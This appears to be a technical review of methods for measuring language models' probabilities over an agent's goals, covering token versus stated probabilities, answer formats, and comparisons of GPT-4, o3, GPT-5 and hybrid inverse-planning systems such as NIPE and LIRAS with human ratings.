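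Labelling the goals A, B and C avoids both problems, although the model may then favour a letter or a position. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) presents pairs of options to the model in both orders and averages the results, which removes much of this bias. Doing the same with three goals would require six orders.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes in which the possible answers have short names. A character who likes or dislikes apples and oranges can open a box nearby or a basket 50 steps away. GPT-4o answered in a fixed format, and the researchers read the probabilities of "box" and "basket" where the choice appears in the answer. They did the same for words describing what the character likes and believes.

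### Counting repeated answers

Another option is to ask for a single goal many times over:

> Which trophy is Alice trying to reach? Answer with one word.

If 74 of 100 answers are "bronze", its estimated probability is 0.74. When a model answers immediately, at a sampling temperature of 1 and with no other restriction on the choice of tokens, the expected share of an answer equals its token probability. Counting answers therefore gives a noisy estimate of token probabilities when they aren't available. The standard error in this example is about 4 percentage points with 100 answers and 8 with 30. A rare goal with a probability of 0.02 is absent from more than half of all sets of 30 answers. Lowering the temperature increases the share of the most common answer, so the estimates also depend on a setting unrelated to Alice.

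### Scoring the action

All these methods ask about the goal. We can instead assume a goal and ask about the action, as in inverse planning:

> Alice wants the bronze trophy, which is 5 steps south of her. Her first step is to the

Here we record the language model's probability of "south" at every step under each goal, and combine the results with Bayes' rule. The language model replaces the Boltzmann formula. Suppose it gives "south" a probability of 0.9 at all four steps if Alice wants bronze. If she wants silver, it gives 0.9 for the first three steps and 0.1 for the fourth, when she is already standing on the silver trophy. The likelihoods are 0.656 for bronze and 0.073 for silver, so with equal priors, and leaving gold aside, bronze has a posterior of 0.90. The names of the goals matter less here, because we score the same word, "south", under each goal.

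*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied this to videos of a person looking for things in a simulated home. Each of its 600 questions has two answer options. In one scene, James opens a fridge containing two apples, closes it and walks to a cabinet with a bottle of wine inside. The question is whether he has been trying to get wine or an apple.

The system, called BIP-ALM, first converts the video and text into facts, such as an apple being in the fridge, and a list of actions. Each possible answer becomes a hypothesis about the person's goal and present belief. For the earlier steps, the system estimates the person's beliefs from what he could see. It then gives a language model the state of the home, the assumed goal and the belief at each step, and reads off the probability of the action that the person took. The comparison is a ratio:

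odds = (P(belief₁) ÷ P(belief₂)) × (P(action 1 | hypothesis 1) ÷ P(action 1 | hypothesis 2)) × (the same ratio for action 2) × …

The first factor compares how plausible the two assumed beliefs are, given what the person has seen. The goals have equal priors, which cancel. Odds of 4 to 1 mean a posterior of 0.8. Someone who wanted an apple would probably have taken one, so closing the fridge is unlikely under the apple hypothesis and shifts the odds towards wine.

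Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two fairly small language models on simulated behaviour for this task, and the better one answered 77% of the questions correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4V answering directly. They observed that the action probabilities were sometimes wrong because language models make planning mistakes. Small errors can become large when these probabilities are multiplied together. The videos contain 36 actions on average, and if the model overestimates the probability of each action by 10% under one hypothesis, the odds are off by a factor of 1.1³⁶, or about 31.

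The observed action can also be something a person says. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, built a shopping assistant that prompts a language model to role-play as a person with a particular goal, then computes the probability of the customer's words. "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. Their formula divides each likelihood by the total over all goals, but this divisor is the same for every goal and cancels out in Bayes' rule.

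### Letting the model name the goals

Sometimes there is no list of candidates to begin with:

> What is Alice most likely trying to do? Answer in a few words.

Researchers then have to decide which answers count as the same goal. Suppose that, for the friend who walks to the kitchen, ten answers are four of "get a snack", two of "make a sandwich", three of "get a drink" and one of "make tea". If we count each answer separately, "get a snack" has the highest probability, 0.4. If we group the answers into food and drink, food has 0.6. Both groupings are reasonable, but a study that compares models with people should group both sets of answers by the same rule.

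A language model can also propose only the candidate goals, while another method assigns their probabilities. In the shopping assistant, a language model proposes goals from the conversation so far, and the system scores the customer's words to determine how likely each goal is. The system removes a goal if it stays the least likely for more than a set number of rounds. A goal that the model never proposes gets no probability, even if it would have explained the conversation well.

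### Why the answers need not agree

Suppose a model has correctly worked out that the posterior probability that Alice is after the bronze trophy is 0.74. If we ask for that probability, it should write 0.74. If we ask which trophy Alice is after, it should say "bronze" every time, because that is the best single guess. The token probability of "bronze" and its share of repeated answers would then both be close to 1, without contradicting the stated 0.74. For those two methods to give 0.74 as well, the model would have to answer "bronze" only 74% of the time.

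A written number is also sampled from the model's token probabilities. The model might write 75 with a probability of 0.6, 80 with 0.3 and 50 with 0.1. A single answer therefore depends partly on chance, while the average over many answers is about 74. The numbers can also depend on whether the model rates the goals separately or together. It can give both silver and bronze 80 when it rates them one at a time, but not when the two have to share a total of 100.

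Action scoring can give different results from all of these. When Muchovej and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's predictions of what characters would do, the resulting posteriors did not match the model's direct answers about beliefs and desires.

### Stated and token probabilities compared

Hu and Levy made an early comparison between reading a language model's word probabilities directly and asking the model a question. They tested three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, all from before chat assistants dominated research. In one task, they compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the", and also asked the models which word was more likely to come next. Across the tasks, reading the probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as asking, and the two methods agreed less as the question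 became less like plain next-word prediction.

Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a question about language does not show that it lacks the underlying knowledge. The same caution applies to goals, but their ranking of the methods may not. Next-word probabilities are direct evidence of what a model has learned about English, but Alice's goal is a fact about Alice rather than about English. Hu and Levy also read token probabilities in both conditions, so their experiment compares two kinds of prompt and doesn't test probabilities that the model writes in its answer.

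Kim and Kang compared the probabilities that five open models stated in writing with the models' token probabilities, using four sets of factual questions. They kept each model's answer and stated probability fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability. The answers' average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a guess and a probability.

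| Score for the same answers | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

AUROC is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. By this measure, stated probabilities did better than token probabilities in one context and worse in the other. The calibration errors of the two token scores look the same, although the scores were mostly too low after the bare question and mostly too high after the original prompt. On each measure, the better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only the clear cases.

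Most of the change came from telling the model to give a short guess, with no mention of confidence. Moving the word "Answer:" had a much smaller effect. A paper therefore needs to include the whole prompt used to obtain the probabilities.

The problem is probably smaller when the candidates are listed. When Kim and Kang showed the options and had the models reply with a letter, changing the context moved the AUROC comparison by only 0.043 on average and never reversed it. The calibration comparison still moved a lot for one of the five models.

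Stated and token probabilities disagreed less in two other comparisons. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) used hard science questions, 191 with Llama-3.3-70B and 30 with GPT-5.2. Both kinds of probability followed similar general trends, but token probabilities varied more and were somewhat offset from stated ones. Michael and colleagues found that the two methods had similar calibration errors for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Stated probabilities were often slightly better calibrated, and token probabilities tended to be higher. However, the models in this second study wrote out their reasoning first, which undermines the comparison.

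### Models that reason before answering

If a model has just written "therefore the answer should be C", the next token is almost certain to be C. That token's probability then shows that the model follows its own text, but gives little information about how certain the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues planned the comparison between the two kinds of probability before running the study, and noticed this conflict in the process.

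The probability we want is an average over everything the model might have written first:

P(bronze) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(bronze | reasoning)

Suppose a model's reasoning ends in favour of bronze 70% of the time and silver 30% of the time. The model's probability of answering "bronze" is then about 0.7, but the probability measured after any one reasoning text would be something like 0.99 or 0.01. Measuring it before the reasoning doesn't help because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, the reasoning determines the final answer. Generating many reasoning texts and averaging the probabilities measured after each one gives the right figure, but takes much more computation.

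The probabilities are often unavailable. Kamath and colleagues found them inaccessible for most leading reasoning models and used written ratings instead. Michael and colleagues could not get them for OpenAI's o3 and found those from DeepSeek unusable. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing models' outputs, can obtain them from OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 2.0 and later models, and some open models, depending on which company hosts them.

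Even a provider that returns token probabilities may return them for only the few most likely tokens. If a goal is missing from that list, its probability is unknown, but no higher than that of the least likely token listed. Action scoring also needs the probabilities of words that the model didn't choose. Hu and Levy reported that, two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI removed this function from one of its last models that still offered it. Researchers who run an open model on their own computers don't have these restrictions.

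### The format of the answer

Researchers use programs to extract the numbers from the model's answer, so they usually prescribe a layout. Michael and colleagues required JSON, a common format in which each value has a label. Gusmão and colleagues required a fixed template with a line for each goal. Neither group tried its questions in a second layout, so their results don't show how much the layout affects the probabilities.

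The scale affects the confidence ratings a model gives. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and state their confidence as a whole number. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its confidence ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases, and GPT-5.2 gave 95 in 42%.

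Dai and Wang then tried other scales, and 0 to 20 worked best for every model. They compared the scales by metacognitive efficiency, where 1 means that the confidence ratings capture all the available information about whether an answer is right. On the 0 to 20 scale, efficiency rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. Unusual ranges caused problems. On a scale from 3 to 38, 9% to 21% of ratings fell clearly outside the range.

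Part of the 0 to 20 scale's advantage over coarser scales may come from how Dai and Wang defined high confidence. They counted confidence as high if it was above 0.9 or 0.95 of the range, so on a scale from 0 to 5 only a 5 qualifies. They also studied confidence in a single answer, so it is unclear whether 0 to 20 is the best scale for dividing probability among several goals.

Rounding matters little for Alice, since 0.75 is close to 0.74, but it matters more for unlikely goals. In Michael and colleagues' lifespan-guessing task, 91% of the probabilities from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from reasoning models. Rounding to multiples of 0.05 turns a probability of 0.02 into 0 or 0.05, and a 0 risks an infinite log score. With 20 candidates, a model that writes only multiples of 0.05 can't favour one goal without giving another a probability of zero.

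A list of goals may also need an "other" option. Without one, probabilities that must add up to 1 cannot indicate that none of the candidates fits. Separate ratings can, because they can all be low, provided they are not normalised. Ma and colleagues include an "Unspecified Goal", for which the language model role-plays a person without any stated goal. If a customer asks for "something refreshing" and the candidates are cocoa and noodles, the unspecified goal explains the words best, so the system looks for new candidates. If people in an experiment had no such option, there are no human answers to compare with the model's "other" share, and researchers have to drop it and rescale the rest or run the model without it.

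A model can explain its scores before or after giving them. Gusmão and colleagues asked for the scores first so that the explanation could not influence them. GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores, for instance by naming a block as important when the scores did not reflect this. Gusmão and colleagues suggest that reasoning first might help, but did not test it.

A template controls only the visible answer. In that study, the open-weight model GPT-OSS produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-4o produced about 900 with the same template. Most of GPT-OSS's tokens were presumably reasoning before the first score, so comparing the two models partly means comparing reasoning first with scoring first.

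### What happens to unusable answers

Some answers don't follow the requested format, and the rules for extracting a probability from them are part of the measurement. Kim and Kang's program looks for a number after the label "Probability:" and otherwise takes the first standalone number between 0 and 1. It used the second rule for 331 of 19,604 answers, often because a model had put the probability in bold type. Excluding these answers barely changed the results, and other researchers could easily repeat this check.

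Discarding answers is riskier, because the ones that fail are rarely a random sample. In Kim and Kang's study, the worst-affected model lost about 10% of its answers to one set of questions, often because long answers reached the length limit before giving the probability. Suppose a model gets 90% of 60 easy scenes and 50% of 40 hard ones right, so its overall accuracy is 74%. If half of its answers to the hard scenes are unusable, its accuracy on the remaining 80 scenes is 80%, although it is no better at inferring goals.

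Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that all the models had answered in a usable form. This compares the models on the same questions, but it discards a question whenever any one model fails on it. With 11 models that each fail on a random 5% of questions, only 57% of the questions would remain. Their set of 230 logic questions from a law school admission test shrank to 86, while a set of 1,000 science questions lost only five. The logic questions were among the hardest, so the filtering removed far more of the hard questions than of the easy ones.

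They also dropped 54 answers such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", and a few that gave every option a probability of zero, because they had no scoring rule for such answers and did not want to invent one afterwards. In goal inference, though, these answers may come from the scenes where the model is most uncertain, and the experiment is supposed to measure that uncertainty.

The opposite policy, counting every unusable answer as wrong, treats formatting errors as errors in goal inference, as happened with a small model in the planning puzzles. Asking again until the format is right can also bias the distribution. Suppose 70 of 100 answers name bronze and 30 name silver, but 10 of the silver answers are too hesitant to fit the template. The share of bronze among the usable answers is then 0.78 instead of 0.70, and more attempts under the same rules would only estimate 0.78 more precisely.

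## How closely do models' goal ratings match human ratings?

The match between a language model's goal ratings and people's depends on the model and on how unusual the scene is. In a 2023 experiment, GPT-4's ratings agreed moderately well with people's overall, but hardly at all on scenes with an unfamiliar rule. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 handled most of the unfamiliar rules but had trouble with one. Both experiments also tested a hybrid model, in which a language model supplies parts of the problem and a separate program computes the posterior. The hybrids' ratings were closer to people's overall than those of the language models alone, though o3 equalled or slightly beat one of the hybrids on several tasks.

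### Trophies behind locked doors

The 2023 experiment is the gameshow study by Ying and colleagues. Its 18 text scenes come in four variants. Three variants have locked doors, so the keys Alice picks up are evidence about where she is going.

| Variant | Rule | Example | Likely goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic keys | Any key opens any door, once | Gold is behind two doors, silver behind one, bronze behind none. Alice picks up two keys. | Gold |
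| Same-coloured keys | A key opens doors of its own colour | Gold and silver are behind a yellow door, bronze behind a red one. Alice picks up a red key. | Bronze |
| Different-coloured keys | A key opens doors of any colour except its own | Gold and silver are behind a yellow door, bronze behind a red one. Alice picks up a yellow key. | Bronze |
| Spatial | No doors or keys | Alice walks 4 steps south, past the silver trophy and towards the bronze. | Bronze |

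In the colour variants, players lose points for picking up keys they don't need, which makes each key a strong clue.

The hybrid model, NIPE, uses GPT-3.5 only to translate the scene into code, partly in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for objects, actions and their effects. A sentence about the layout becomes a constraint, and the program generates a map that satisfies it. A rule about keys becomes a definition of the action "unlock", including the conditions Alice must meet to open a door. A sentence about her behaviour becomes either a series of moves or a fact, for example that she is holding a red key. The program then finds the shortest plan for each trophy and computes the posterior by inverse planning, as in the earlier calculation for Alice.

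For comparison, Ying and colleagues had the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the trophies directly from 1 to 7, and averaged each model's answers.

| System | Correlation with human ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| NIPE | 0.93 | 0.88 to 0.95 |
| GPT-4, rating directly | 0.66 | 0.40 to 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5, rating directly | 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.36 |

GPT-4's ratings matched human ratings well on the generic and same-coloured keys, moderately on the spatial scenes, and hardly at all on the different-coloured keys. In one scene with different-coloured keys, Alice picks up a yellow key when gold and silver are behind a yellow door. The prompt included the example that yellow keys can't unlock yellow doors, but GPT-4 rated gold 6, silver 6 and bronze 1, and explained that the yellow key would let her reach gold or silver. People rated bronze well above gold and silver, which they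 rated about equally low.

On a scene like this, the correlation between the model and people is about −1, because the model gives its lowest rating to the one trophy that stands out and people give it their highest. In other scenes with the same rule, GPT-4's ratings were close to the human ones. Across both kinds of scene, the correlation was near zero, which could easily be mistaken for random answering. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated negatively with human ratings on this variant, and Ying and colleagues suspect that the model was only matching colours.

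GPT-3.5 was much better at translating rules into code than at rating goals. For the variant with different-coloured keys, its prompt contained a worked example of the same-colour rule, and it had to write the new rule in code. NIPE's correlation with people stayed high on this variant, so most of the translations must have been right. A language model can express a rule correctly in code and still fail to apply it when rating goals. The two tasks weren't equally hard, though, because GPT-3.5 had examples to follow when translating and the researchers discarded code that didn't run.

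In the other notable failure, mentioned earlier, both language models favoured silver although Alice had walked past it. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may be because silver is closer to her, but that is true only at her starting point. After four steps south she is one step from both silver and bronze, so distance from her current position would not explain a preference for silver.

### Did people and models answer the same question?

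Ying and colleagues write that they tested the language models under exactly the same conditions as people, but the question in their appendix's sample prompt doesn't quite match the one people answered. People rated how likely it was that the player was "trying to reach this trophy", while GPT-4 was asked, "How likely is Alice picking up the trophies?"

The difference could matter when Alice walks past the silver trophy. A reader might rate silver highly because they suppose she picked it up on her way, while still thinking that she was trying to reach bronze. The appendix shows this wording only for a scene with keys, so we can't be sure that the spatial scenes used it. The wording doesn't explain the mistake about the yellow key, because GPT-4 got the rule wrong in its explanation.

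The sample prompt also asks for an explanation, which people didn't have to give, and leaves out the labels on the seven-point scale, though it may be an excerpt from a longer prompt. GPT-4 gave its ratings before the explanation, so it couldn't work through the rule in writing first. Ying and colleagues say future work should test step-by-step reasoning.

Several other details are inconsistent or missing:

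- The main text gives 30 answers per scene from each language model, and the appendix gives 20. This matters little. If single ratings vary by about one point, the standard error of the average is 0.18 with 30 answers and 0.22 with 20.
- The only sampling temperature in the paper, 1.2, applies to NIPE's translations. Without the setting for the direct ratings, nobody can repeat them exactly, and we don't know how much variation there was to average out.
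- Each person supposedly saw seven scenes from a single variant, but 18 scenes can't supply four variants with seven each.
- Some people in the generic variant saw a different-coloured scene by mistake, and the other way round, until the researchers corrected this partway through.
- The paper doesn't give NIPE's value of β or explain how the researchers chose it, so some of the 0.93 could come from tuning.
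- There is no split-half figure for the human ratings, so we can't tell how far GPT-4's 0.66 was from the highest score it could have reached.

NIPE also relied heavily on the researchers, who wrote the planning program, restricted the maps it could draw and supplied two or three examples for each translation. The language models that rated directly were given no examples. The figures of 0.93 and 0.66 therefore compare a carefully built system with a plain prompt to a 2023 model, and a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

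### The same mazes under different rules

The 2025 study by Ying and colleagues used newer models, and pictures as well as text. In its hybrid, LIRAS (Language-Informed Rational Agent Synthesis), Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, writes the rules in PDDL, lists the possible goals and beliefs, and identifies what is in each square of the scene. A separate program reconstructs the moves and computes the posterior, starting from equal priors. The instructions to Gemini set the agent's rationality to 1 by default, which suggests the researchers didn't tune it to the human ratings for each task.

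Two of the tasks came from earlier psychology experiments. In the food-truck task, which has 78 scenes, observers infer what a student wants and believes. In the other, which has 47 scenes, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to reach a space station and can pick up care packages on the way. Observers infer how hard each terrain is to cross and how much the astronaut values each package.

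The remaining tasks were gem mazes, in which a player collects keys to reach one of four gems. In the ordinary version, with 32 animations, a key opens one door of its own colour. Three other versions, with 16 animations each, changed the rule in the instructions:

- **Two keys:** each door needs two keys of its colour.
- **Reusable keys:** one key opens every door of its colour.
- **Inverse rule:** a key opens one door of a different colour.

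A fifth version, with 30 scenes, had an assistant helping the player to get a gem. Twenty people rated each version.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3 received the same pictures and instructions as LIRAS. They reasoned step by step, and the researchers averaged three answers from each. The table shows the correlation between each system's ratings and the average human ratings. The "ablated" column is for a version of LIRAS in which Gemini does the final inference (explained below).

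| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 | LIRAS, ablated | LIRAS, full | Human split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.80 | – |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.75 | – |
| Astronaut: rewards | 0.11 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.87 | – |
| Astronaut: costs | 0.02 | −0.17 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.75 | – |
| Maze: ordinary rule | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
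| Maze: two keys | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Maze: reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Maze: inverse rule | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Maze: two players | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The food-truck and astronaut rows have no split-half figures because the original researchers published only average ratings.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with people weakly or not at all on most tasks. OpenAI's o3 did far better, and on the mazes it was close to LIRAS. Its average over the five maze versions was 0.72, compared with 0.76 for LIRAS, but without the reusable-keys version both averages are about 0.76. On the inverse rule, which is the most similar to the rule GPT-4 got wrong in 2023, o3 scored 0.79 and LIRAS 0.74, but with only 16 animations that difference could easily be chance. The difference on reusable keys is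 much larger, with o3 at 0.52 and LIRAS at 0.75, though the 95% intervals still overlap slightly.

LIRAS had a bigger lead on the two older tasks, food trucks and astronauts, where its average correlation over four rows of the table was 0.79 and o3's was 0.53. When discussing these tasks, Ying and colleagues give o3's average as 0.63, but that is its average over all nine rows. The tasks favour inverse planning to some extent, because the researchers chose them knowing that hand-built inverse-planning models already fitted the human judgements well.

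On the same astronaut scenes, o3 scores 0.80 for costs but only 0.33 for rewards. This may be because a detour around a patch of terrain is fairly direct evidence that crossing it is costly, whereas judging how much the astronaut values a package takes two steps. An observer has to estimate the cost of the trip and then decide what reward would have made it worthwhile.

On the mazes, LIRAS and o3 both score well below the corrected limit of about 0.92 to 0.94, although Ying and colleagues describe LIRAS's scores as roughly at the noise ceiling.

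### One animation, two rules

Ying and colleagues give an example of what went wrong with the reusable keys. The player takes a few steps up and then turns right. Under the ordinary rule, people thought gem B was the most likely goal, because a player who wanted any other gem would have gone for a closer blue key on the left. Under the reusable rule, a single blue key at the top right opens both blue doors on the way to gem A, so turning right makes as much sense for A as for B, and people rated the two almost equally.

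LIRAS reproduced this change, but o3's ratings moved in the opposite direction. The o3 model rated A and B about equally under the ordinary rule and favoured B when the keys were reusable.

An answer in the paper's appendix, apparently from o3, gives gem A a 10% probability, B 60%, C 5% and D 25% when keys are reusable. The explanation correctly describes a player fetching one blue key and opening two doors with it. It then treats the length of that route as evidence against gem A and calls B the most natural target.

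In inverse planning, the likelihood depends on whether the moves so far were efficient for a goal, so a long route ahead is not in itself evidence against that goal. Turning right was efficient for both goals. Distance can still matter through the prior. If A and B were the only candidates, with A 20 steps away and B 5, NIPE's distance-based prior would give B 0.80 and A 0.20, while LIRAS's equal priors would give each 0.50. People's ratings in this scene fit equal priors better, so o3 did disagree with people. But its answer would be sensible for an observer who expects players to go for nearby gems.

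A single animation can't show how often this happens. The study's design would allow a better test, because all 16 animations with reusable keys also appear under the ordinary rule. We could measure how much people's rating of each gem changed between the two rules, do the same for the model, and correlate the changes. Ying and colleagues instead report a separate correlation for each rule. o3's correlation falls from 0.73 to 0.52, but the first figure covers 32 animations and the second only 16, so the two aren't directly comparable.

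### What the ablation shows

LIRAS might beat Gemini 2.0 Flash because its program is better at inferring goals, or only because the program works from a formal description instead of a picture. To separate these explanations, Ying and colleagues ran an ablation that removed the program. Gemini wrote the formal description as before, then rated the goals itself, given both the description and the original scene.

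Over the five mazes, the average correlation was 0.23 for Gemini alone, 0.37 for Gemini with the formal description and 0.76 for the full system. Most of the improvement came from having a program do the inference. The difference was clearest for the inverse rule, where the correlation was −0.11 for the ablated version and 0.74 for the full system. Like GPT-3.5 in the gameshow study, Gemini could write the rule as code but did not apply it properly when rating goals.

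On the food-truck and astronaut tasks, the ablated version and Gemini alone both averaged about 0.09, which fits Ying and colleagues' statement that the ablated version did no better. In the mazes, however, the ablated version scored higher on four of the five versions, by 0.07 to 0.42. The intervals are wide, but the formal description may well have helped there.

The ablation used only one small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose low scores may partly reflect trouble reading long passages of PDDL. o3 never received the formal description, so we don't know whether it would have closed the remaining gap. It is also unclear from the paper whether the ablated version's ratings were averages of three answers, like those of the other language models. Ying and colleagues found that single answers varied more and agreed less with people.

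### Agreement without the same reasoning

When Ying and colleagues asked o3 to justify its answers, they found factual mistakes and illogical statements even where its ratings looked similar to human ones. o3's actual reasoning was hidden, so these justifications may not reflect how it reached its answers. Still, the mistakes are a reason to be careful about treating 0.79 on the inverse rule as proof that o3 planned each route as a person would.

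The written reasoning of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash was visible and contained widespread errors. For the animation described above, Gemini wrote that the player had not moved towards gem B and that B needed no key, but still treated the lack of movement as evidence against B being the goal. Some of these models' low scores may therefore come from misreading the animation.

LIRAS makes its assumptions easier to inspect, but it needs the problem to be defined unusually clearly. The instructions have to list the possible actions and state rules that people would take for granted, such as the rule that nobody can walk through a building. The system reads the maze one square at a time and tries again when its code fails to run. It can't yet handle continuous movement, and the researchers warn that it may not work on new kinds of scene.

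*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) applies another hybrid to ordinary social situations. Llama 3.3 suggested what else two people could have done, and a program inferred their desires or how close they were. The results correlated with human judgements at about 0.99, but this used averages over 16 stories, which smooth out errors on individual stories. The paper mainly compares the program with simpler versions of itself, so it doesn't show how well Llama would have done by rating the stories directly.

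### Tests of newer models

Two studies from 2026 compare later models with human goal judgements. The first, *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 animations of two simple shapes moving in a walled space. The shapes might carry an object together, fight over it or chase each other, and each shape could have any of 36 goals. Twenty people judged each animation. They identified the right goal 78% of the time, and their split-half correlation was 0.92.

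Gemini 2.5 Pro was less accurate than an inverse-planning program that simulated the physics of each scene, and its judgements were less like people's. A second inverse-planning program, which ignored the physics, also did worse than the first. Inverse planning evidently needs a model of the scene that includes what matters to people, such as whether a shape is strong enough to move an object. When the shapes competed for the same object, even the program with physics was right about their goals only 59% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

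GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the newest model in a known test of this kind. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) showed 60 people pictures of five coloured blocks, with a hand reaching for one or two of them. In the goal questions, people saw two possible final arrangements and used a slider to show which they thought the builder was aiming for. In the action questions, they saw the final arrangement and judged which of two first moves the builder had made.

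The researchers compared these ratings with those of a planning program that simulates the builder's hands and the effect of gravity on the blocks. The program's ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with people's across the goal and action questions combined, significantly higher than GPT-5's correlation. The paper shows GPT-5's result only in a chart, and there were only 17 distinct problems, about half of which concerned goals.

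GPT-5's instructions for the goal questions also contained a serious mistake. They introduced the two candidate arrangements with the sentence "The block configurations shown in this image pair are identical", which is false because the arrangements are the two alternatives to choose between. The sentence is true of the action questions, where both pictures show the starting blocks, and the researchers probably carried it over by accident. GPT-5 may have ignored it because the pictures plainly differed, but a model that took it literally would have had no reason to prefer either arrangement.

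The action questions had a milder problem, similar to the one in the gameshow study. People judged which action the builder had taken, while GPT-5 judged which action was "better for achieving" the final arrangement. The two questions usually have the same answer, but builders don't always choose the better move. We can't treat the test as good evidence about GPT-5 until it is rerun with corrected prompts.

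GPT-5 has done well on a different kind of social task. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played repeated games against computer opponents. GPT-5 did better than the human players at a version of rock-paper-scissors, where it adjusted to opponents of different sophistication. In a game about whether an employee should work or shirk, its earnings were not significantly different from theirs. Players do well in these games by predicting an opponent's next move, so the results don't show whether GPT-5 would divide probability among goals as people do.

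The CogGym benchmark includes some newer models, but it covers common-sense reasoning in general and doesn't give a separate figure for mazes or trophies. Several stronger models have come out since GPT-5, with no known results on the gameshow, maze or block tasks. The 0.66 for GPT-4 and the 0.52 for o3 therefore come from older models, and current ones may do considerably better.

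## Are the models' goal probabilities calibrated?

A model's goal probabilities are calibrated if the goals it gives an 80% probability are correct about 80% of the time. No known study has tested this directly for language models. Gusmão and colleagues came closest with their planning-puzzle experiment. They knew the true goals and asked for a probability for every candidate, but they scored only the goals that each model ranked first. Their results show how well models use additional evidence, but not whether the probabilities are calibrated. For evidence on calibration, we have to rely on studies of other questions, where the same model can be far too confident on one task and underconfident on another.

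*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibration" in an unrelated sense. Its "evidence calibration" means adjusting how much each event counts towards a claim about a character's mind, and the paper reports accuracy.

### Guessing a goal from part of a plan

Gusmão and colleagues used four kinds of puzzle. Each puzzle has a list of candidate goals and a plan that achieves one of them. The model receives the rules in PDDL, the starting state, the candidates and some of the plan's actions. In Blocks World, the agent stacks lettered blocks into towers, and there are about 20 candidates. Campus has two candidates and very short plans. Driverlog, in which trucks deliver packages, and Dock-Worker Robots each have about seven candidates, but the full plans in Dock-Worker Robots run to about 50 actions.

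The models received 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the actions in a plan. The missing actions could come from anywhere in the plan, so a list might go straight from picking up one block to picking up another.

For comparison, the researchers ran a conventional program that uses landmarks. A landmark is an action that the agent must take to reach a goal, whichever plan it follows. If block C is on top of block A and the goal is to have A on B, then lifting C off A is a landmark. The program calculates the share of each goal's landmarks that the agent has completed and picks the goal with the highest share. For example, it would pick a goal with three of four landmarks completed (0.75) over one with three of six (0.5).

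The program and the models can both return several goals tied for first. An answer counts as correct for accuracy if the true goal is among them, so a model that always returned every candidate goal would score 100%. Gusmão and colleagues therefore also report spread, the average number of goals returned, and precision. An answer's precision is 1 if it names only the true goal, 1/2 if the true goal ties with one other, and 0 if the true goal is missing. Average precision is the chance of being right if we picked one of the tied goals at random.

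| | Accuracy at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% | Spread, 10% → 100% | Precision, 10% → 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8 | 59.4 | 69.0 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 1.3 → 1.2 | 39.4 → 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 68.5 | 76.7 | 85.5 | 96.9 | 4.9 → 1.3 | 27.6 → 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 37.1 | 45.5 | 55.0 | 78.5 | 4.6 → 1.3 | 14.9 → 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 44.8 | 4.1 → 1.8 | 16.4 → 32.1 |
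| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 0.1 → 0.3 | 3.0 → 23.9 |

GPT-OSS, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, used the evidence best. Its lead over the landmark program with 10% of the plan is misleading, because GPT-OSS named about five goals per puzzle and the program's precision was higher. With the full plan, GPT-OSS named barely more than one goal per puzzle and was usually right.

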